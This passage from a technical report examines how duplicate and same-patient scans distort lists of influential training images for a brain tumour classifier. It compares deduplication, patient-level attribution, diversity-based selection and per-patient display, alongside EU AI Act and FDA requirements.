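The debugging list is for someone who can correct the data or retrain the network. It should start from the training set and show each image once, with its label, source group, loss and the number of test cases for which it ranked high. The images should be sorted with those that ranked high most often at the top. A clinician's list starts from one patient, and an image that appears for every patient takes up space that a more relevant case could fill.

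Barshan and colleagues, who also distinguish between these readers, argue that overlapping, badly fitted examples don't inspire confidence in an end user. That is a reasonable description of how users react, but confidence is a poor goal if the model depends on a mislabelled scan. The user would then be right to doubt the model, and a more varied list would hide the problem.

A manufacturer that keeps the scores can use them to produce both the list for clinicians and the list for auditors. If auditors receive only the lists prepared for clinicians, a method such as relative influence may have ranked the suspicious images lower. Auditors should ask which score produced the lists and request the unadjusted scores.

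### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes much medical image software as high-risk, because the medical device regulations are among the product laws it builds on. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 so that the high-risk requirements apply to such products from 2 August 2028. The requirements apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to a separate list of uses.

The main rules on data are in the amended text of *Article 10*, published by the European Commission. Training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Manufacturers must have suitable practices covering the origin of the data, labelling and cleaning, possible biases, and gaps that prevent compliance. A recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya makes clear that the standard for errors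 also applies to labels.

These duties match several of the audit purposes above, but Article 10 mentions neither duplicates nor example-based explanations. A slice stored twice with the correct label is not obviously an error. The article's wording fits much better when two copies of a slice have different diagnoses, because at least one diagnosis must be wrong. Someone could also argue that a training set dominated by a few patients isn't sufficiently representative, but the article sets no limit on images per patient.

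Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, an unofficial copy of the Act with its definitions inserted, defines testing data as data used for "an independent evaluation" that confirms a system's expected performance before sale. Copies of training images in the test set seem hard to reconcile with that purpose, although the definition doesn't explicitly bar the same patient from appearing in both sets.

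Under *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, deployers such as hospitals must be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the accompanying information to describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", and to include relevant information about the training and test data "when appropriate". These provisions don't specify the type of explanation, or oblige a manufacturer to show training images or state how many patients a list of them represents.

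The European Union's amendment also helps with audits for missing groups. Manufacturers of high-risk systems may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work, but independent researchers do not have this power.

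Several provisions could narrow these duties for medical software:

- By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that particular requirements, including those in Articles 10 and 13, may apply only in part.
- A system on the market before August 2028 comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
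- The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change how the Act treats medical devices. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), it would make the device rules the primary framework.

A classifier sold in 2027 could therefore stay outside these data rules for years if its design does not change. The amendment leaves open whether retraining it on corrected labels would count as a significant change.

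### What the FDA recommends

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image software as a device. Its most relevant document is a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which recommends what manufacturers should document so that the agency can judge safety and effectiveness. The agency's summary of the draft mentions neither duplicate images nor example-based explanations. The recommendations are non-binding, and the draft is marked "Not for implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, October 2026) reported that finalising the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

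An audit that finds wrong labels may lead to retraining. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes to AI software that a manufacturer plans in advance, which might include retraining on corrected data.

Explanations matter more directly in the rules for clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals recommendations. Some of this software is exempt from device regulation. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA's main concern with AI in such software is whether the professional can understand the basis for a recommendation. But according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, the exemption excludes software intended to analyse a medical image, so a glioma classifier remains a device however well its list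 of similar past cases explains its recommendations.

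## Ways to remove repetition, and what each costs

To reduce repetition, a manufacturer can delete copies before training, treat each patient as a unit in scoring, reward variety in selection, or show one image per patient on the screen. Only deleting copies before training changes the classifier itself.

### Deleting copies before training

The manufacturer keeps one image from each set of near-duplicates, deletes the rest and trains the network again, so the deleted copies can't appear on a list.

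However, the retrained classifier may give different predictions. In the earlier ridge example, deleting three of the four copies of image A lowers the prediction from 1.05 to 0.75. If hospitals already use the original classifier, the manufacturer has to validate the retrained one. The retrained classifier's lists also won't explain decisions the original made.

Studies of non-medical images give mixed evidence on whether removing repeated images improves accuracy. Aghabagherloo and colleagues describe CE-Dedup, a hash-based method that shrank training sets by up to 75% with some loss of accuracy. In their own CIFAR-10 experiments, the network overfitted once the number of randomly chosen copies passed a threshold, so deleting copies should improve accuracy there. These results are compatible because exact copies add no new information, while a hash that matches loosely also deletes images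 that only look alike.

How much real variation is lost depends on which images the manufacturer counts as repeats. Deleting exact copies would change nothing in the figshare brain collection, which has none. Keeping one slice for each of its 233 patients would delete 92% of the slices, including any that show a feature absent from the patient's remaining slice.

A gentler option is to keep all of a patient's $m$ slices but weight each by $1/m$ in the training loss. Four copies of A, each weighted by 1/4, then affect the model exactly as one copy would, and the network can still learn different things from slices that differ. But all the slices stay in the training set, so they can still fill the list of training images given as an explanation.

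Deletion can also destroy evidence of a labelling error. Some near-duplicates in the merged brain collection have conflicting diagnoses, and software that keeps only one image chooses between them arbitrarily. A radiologist should reread those images before any are deleted.

These methods don't remove globally influential images, since a badly fitted scan may have no copies. Deleting copies can even make the remaining image more influential. When A's three copies are deleted, its error rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and its leave-one-out score rises from 0.05 to 0.5, so it may now appear in lists where none of its copies appeared.

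### Scoring patients instead of images

The score that best fits the question "how much did this patient matter?" comes from leaving out the whole patient. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, define such a score for any division of the training set into groups. For patient $j$, with images $G_j$, it is

$$\tau_j = \mathbb{E}\left[g(\theta)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[g(\theta_{-G_j})\right]$$

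where $g$ is the quantity to explain, such as the probability of "high-grade" for the test case, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random training runs. One run per model would mean 234 trainings for the figshare patients instead of 3,065 for the separate slices. The effect should also be easier to distinguish from the randomness of training, because removing 13 slices is a bigger change than removing one.

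Retraining 234 times still takes a lot of computation. A faster version adds up the gradients of all the patient's images and computes one influence score from the sum. Because the influence formula is linear, this score equals the sum of the separate scores, but the software can compute the gradients in batches. Ley and colleagues report speedups of 10 to 50 times for group versions of influence functions, TracIn and a related method called TRAK, though the attributions were somewhat less accurate. Their data included handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and text, but no medical images.

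Adding up scores doesn't undo masking, which is why the sum for A's four copies was only 0.16 instead of 0.8. Koh and colleagues tested a better estimate, called a one-step Newton approximation. It replaces the Hessian of the full training set with the Hessian of the data that would remain, and so allows for how weakly those data hold the model in place. For $c$ identical copies with leverage $h$, this divides the sum by $1 - c\,h$:

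$$\frac{0.16}{1 - 4 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

This is exact here, as it always is for a squared-error loss. Koh and colleagues also found it close to the results of retraining on most of the datasets they tried, all with logistic regression.

The software needs a new matrix for each patient, which is infeasible for a whole network but manageable for its last layer. With 512 embedding entries and four classes, the matrix has 2,048 rows, and an ordinary computer can invert it in seconds. This would probably be a good way to score patients using the last layer, though it would miss the effect of their images on earlier layers.

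*Integrated Influence* proposes altering the training data, rather than deleting images, to erase an image's unique information and remove its connections to similar images.

### Rewarding variety in the list

A selection method takes the scores as given and chooses a set of images that work well together. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, choose the set $S$ of $k$ images that maximises

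$$\sum_{i \in S} I_i + \gamma R(S), \qquad R(S) = \kappa - \sum_{u,v \in S} \phi(u,v)$$

Here $I_i$ is an image's influence, $\phi(u,v)$ is the similarity of two images and $\kappa$ is a constant. $R$ is large when the chosen images differ from one another. Trying every set would take too long, so the software adds one image at a time, always the one that raises the total most. The weight $\gamma$ controls how strongly similarity is penalized, and $\gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary top-k list.

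For a network trained on small pictures of clothing, accepting 10% less influence made the list of images explaining the whole network 50% more diverse. In the list explaining one misclassified picture, the average distance between images nearly doubled.

Bhatt and colleagues also ran small user studies. In one, 20 people saw points on a plane and drew the boundary they thought the model used. The cosine similarity between the drawn and true boundaries was 0.91 when people saw five diverse points, 0.59 for the five most influential points, and 0.48 for random ones. This is encouraging, but the true boundary was a straight line, which is easy to draw from points scattered along both sides.

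In another study, participants rated a model's trustworthiness at 4.1 out of 5 after seeing a list of diverse images and 2.6 after seeing the most influential images. Both lists described the same kind of classifier, so variety itself seems to have raised trust. That added trust could be harmful when a clinician is checking a label that may be wrong.

#### AIDE

AIDE, the method by Nematov and colleagues, also rewards closeness to the test case. It first discards training examples without unusually high influence in either direction. It then sorts the rest into four groups, by whether they supported or opposed the prediction and whether they share the test case's label. From each group it picks the set that maximises

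$$\sum_{z \in S} \left( \alpha\,|I(z,z')| + \beta\,P(z,z') \right) + \gamma D(S)$$

where $P$ is the similarity between the embeddings of a training example and the test case. The diversity $D$ is 1 minus the average similarity between the chosen examples:

$$D(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{u \neq v} \mathrm{sim}(u,v)$$

With the published weights of $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the diversity term is too weak to remove near-copies. Suppose a list of two already has one slice of patient P. The second can be another slice of P, which has a similarity of 0.98 to both the first slice and the test case, or an equally influential slice of patient Q, with a similarity of 0.75 to both. Choosing Q gains $0.5 \times 0.23 = 0.115$ in diversity but loses $0.8 \times 0.23 = 0.184$ in closeness, so both slices come from P. In longer lists, one replacement raises the average diversity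 even less.

Nematov and colleagues used a separate similarity threshold to stop AIDE from choosing nearly identical examples. This threshold is probably the main reason AIDE avoids copies, but it may still allow two slices of one tumour that look moderately different.

AIDE did well on the test with planted labelling rules that relative influence had failed. On average, 89% of the messages it listed met the rule's condition, compared with 80% for influence functions. Some of that gain may come from sorting by label first, which other methods could also use. AIDE's lists also overlapped more for similar test cases than for dissimilar ones, as they should, and this pattern was clearer than with influence functions.

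AIDE's sorting of influential images into four groups could be more useful to a radiologist than the diversity of those images. When the list includes low-grade tumours, the labels no longer all agree with the classifier. But AIDE selects which groups to show based on whether the prediction seems correct, wrong or ambiguous, and it leaves out the opposing examples when the prediction seems correct. If a wrong prediction were convincing, the radiologist would not see the images most likely to reveal the error, so medical software should probably always show all four groups.

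Nematov and colleagues tested AIDE only on two-class tasks. Their 33 volunteers, mostly researchers and students, rated AIDE without seeing another method for comparison.

#### Variety and outliers

An image can differ from the rest of the list because it shows another typical form of the disease, or because it is a bad scan. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their method will choose a diverse set of outliers if the outliers are influential. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, consider this a serious flaw and propose choosing examples that represent the other influential ones. Their measure, known as facility location, is

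$$F(S) = \sum_{i \in V} \max_{j \in S} \mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

where $V$ is the set of candidates, in their case the 100 most influential examples. Each candidate counts according to how similar it is to its closest representative in the list.

Suppose ten candidates consist of six slices of patient P, three of patient Q and one outlier, with a similarity of 1 within a patient, 0.3 between P and Q, and 0 between the outlier and everything else. To select two images, a pure diversity measure pairs the outlier with a slice of P or Q, because those pairs have a similarity of 0. Facility location selects one slice each of P and Q, which scores $6 + 3 = 9$, while a slice of P and the outlier score only $6 + 0.9 + 1 = 7.9$.

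Copies can reverse this. If the archive holds the outlier three times, P and the outlier score 9.9 and are chosen. On medical data, the software should merge copies and images from the same patient before it chooses representatives, or the number of files will determine what counts as typical. Even then, the method would tend to drop a lone image of a rare tumour, though that image might be the best match for the new patient.

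Schoenegger and Roth compared methods by measuring how well a mix of the selected examples' gradients could reproduce the test case's gradient. The score is in decibels, and 0 means the mix did no better than a vector of zeros. The table gives results for lists of ten examples, using two influence methods and plain word overlap.

| Selection | Influence methods | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest scores | −22.9 and −22.3 | 22.2 |
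| AIDE | −20.7 and −20.4 | 22.1 |
| DIVINE | −17.3 and −19.6 | 23.8 |
| Facility location, equal weight on influence | −20.3 and −20.2 | 30.0 |
| Random | −2.6 and −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Ten lowest scores | −0.1 and −0.1 | −1.0 |

Facility location beat the plain top ten throughout, but DIVINE beat facility location with both influence methods at this setting. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that rewarding diversity is the worse choice. It also gives no count of outliers.

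The low scores for influential examples also need careful interpretation. The weights in the mix must be positive and add up to 1. If they could all be zero, no score would fall below 0. Scores near −20 therefore arise because the selected gradients are too long for the mix to shrink them. The least influential examples score close to 0 largely because their gradients are so short, so their higher scores are not a good reason to show them.

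The research used language models with at most about a billion parameters and included no user study. The formulas need only scores and similarities, so they apply directly to images. DIVINE and AIDE have had some testing on photographs, but facility location in this form has been tested only on text, and none of the three was tested on patients' scans in these experiments. The similarity measure is the weak point, because an embedding may place two slices of one tumour far apart, or a different head angle may count as useful variety.

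Heo and colleagues select examples one at a time and penalise candidates that would change the model in the same direction as those already chosen, so they need no separate diversity measure. On small networks, their selections covered the classes about as evenly as random ones, while other influence methods concentrated on a few classes. They designed the rule for choosing new training data, so its value for explanations is unknown.

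### One image per patient on the screen

If the manufacturer has patient identifiers, the display can fix redundancy without any measure of diversity:

1. Retrieve a long list, such as the 100 highest-scoring images, and extend it if it contains too few patients.
2. Group the images by patient identifier.
3. Group images without an identifier by similarity, and have a person verify the matches.
4. Combine the scores in each group.
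5. Show the highest-scoring image from each of the top $k$ groups, with the number of images it stands for and a way to open the others.

The groups don't depend on the test case, so the manufacturer can do steps 2 and 3 once for the whole training set. The count should separate near-copies from other images of the same patient, such as "one of 13 slices, including two near-copies".

Suppose the long list for the glioma patient has nine images, including two nearly identical files without an identifier:

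| Group | Scores | Sum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient P | 0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Patient Q | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Patient R | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Unknown patient | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The ordinary top-3 list shows three slices of P. Grouping by sum gives P, the unknown patient and R. Grouping by highest score gives P, Q and the unknown patient.

#### Sum or highest score

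The right choice depends on the kind of score. For influence functions and representer points, the sum is a suitable measure of how much a patient contributed, although masking makes an influence sum too low. The software must include all the patient's images, because a sum over the long list alone would leave out low and negative scores. It should also flag patients whose positive and negative scores cancel, because a patient with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 has a sum of zero but may matter a great deal.

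For nearest neighbours, the software should rank each patient by the smallest distance among their slices, because adding the distances would push patients down the list just for having more slices. Even then, a patient with 40 slices has more chances of a close match than a patient with one.

Relative influence needs a group version, which divides the group's influence by the length of its combined parameter shift. Four identical copies have four times the influence and four times the shift of one copy, so the group gets the same score as one copy. Adding the copies' separate relative scores would wrongly give the group four times that score.

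#### Missing and wrong identifiers

When images have no patient numbers, as in much of the merged brain collection, grouping them by similarity can catch near-copies but will often miss two different-looking slices from the same person. The display should mark such images "patient unknown" and shouldn't count them as separate patients.

Existing identifiers can be wrong too, as the national repository audit showed. If the software doesn't link two identifiers that belong to the same person, that person can appear on the list twice.

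A display that groups images of two people as one patient hides a real precedent. One perceptual-hash setting wrongly matched most of the children's chest X-rays, and a display that relied on it could collapse most of an archive into one "patient". Chains of matches can also merge different people, because image A may match B and B may match C even though A and C don't match. Every image in a group should therefore match all the others, not just one of them.

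Wrong merges probably do the most damage with rare tumours, where dropping one patient from a list may remove a third of the known cases. If a group contains conflicting labels, the software should show all of them with their dates. The conflict may come from a wrong merge, a labelling error or a tumour that progressed, and the clinician should know about any of these.

#### Privacy

Images can be grouped by patient without names or hospital numbers. The hospital can give each patient a random code before sharing the images, and the software only checks whether two codes match. But each patient's code must stay the same across data releases, or the software will treat one patient as two.

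Searching for repeated patients without shared codes is more intrusive, because a network that can recognise a person's brain across scans can also link an anonymous research scan to a named hospital record. Hospitals should therefore limit who can run such a search and keep only the resulting groups. Aghabagherloo and colleagues cite a privacy-preserving method by Abadi and colleagues for removing duplicates across language-model datasets held by separate parties. Medical images would need a version that tolerates changes in compression and position.

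A colleague may also be able to recognise the patient from a display that shows a rare tumour, a scan date and a count of 13 slices, so the count may have to be approximate.

### What each remedy leaves in place

| Remedy | Several images of one patient on a list | One odd image on many lists | The same list for a whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete near-duplicates | Removes copies, leaves other slices | Remains | Remains |
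| Relative influence | Remains, and copies may rise | Reduced | Partly reduced |
| Score by patient | Remains unless the display groups them | Remains | Remains |
| Reward diversity | Reduced if the embedding recognises the similarity | May remain or get worse | Remains |
| Show one image per patient | Removed if the identifiers are right | Remains | Remains |

Using relative influence with one image per patient would address the first two faults, but it would sometimes hide the badly fitted images that matter most. For class-level lists, the manufacturer needs a score that uses more detail about the individual case, as HD-Explain does, because rearranging the list won't help if the score ranks the training images in the same order for every glioma.

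### Whether a tidied list is still faithful

Suppose 12 slices from one earlier patient supply 90% of the support for a "high-grade" label. A raw top-5 list shows five of those slices without indicating that they come from the same person. A diverse list of five patients is arguably worse, because it makes the label seem broadly supported when four of those patients contributed little.

The display can avoid both errors by showing each patient's share of the support. With representer points, these shares are exact because the contributions add up to the class score. In the ridge example, the display would show one image of A, labelled "four copies, 76% of the score", and B with 24%. With influence functions, masking makes the shares unreliable, and the Newton estimate would give a better ranking.

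A nearest-neighbour list shows only that certain images are close to the test case. It remains accurate when limited to the closest image from each patient, provided the caption states this limit.

Retraining is the most direct test of an influence list from which repetition has been removed. The manufacturer removes every image of the patients on the list from the training data, retrains several times and measures how much the prediction changes. It then repeats this with an equal number of patients from the raw ranking, and with randomly chosen patients who have the same diagnosis. All three sets should contain about the same number of images, because otherwise a single patient with 40 slices could determine the result. If removing the listed patients changes the prediction no more than removing random ones, then even a varied list doesn't show what the classifier relied on.
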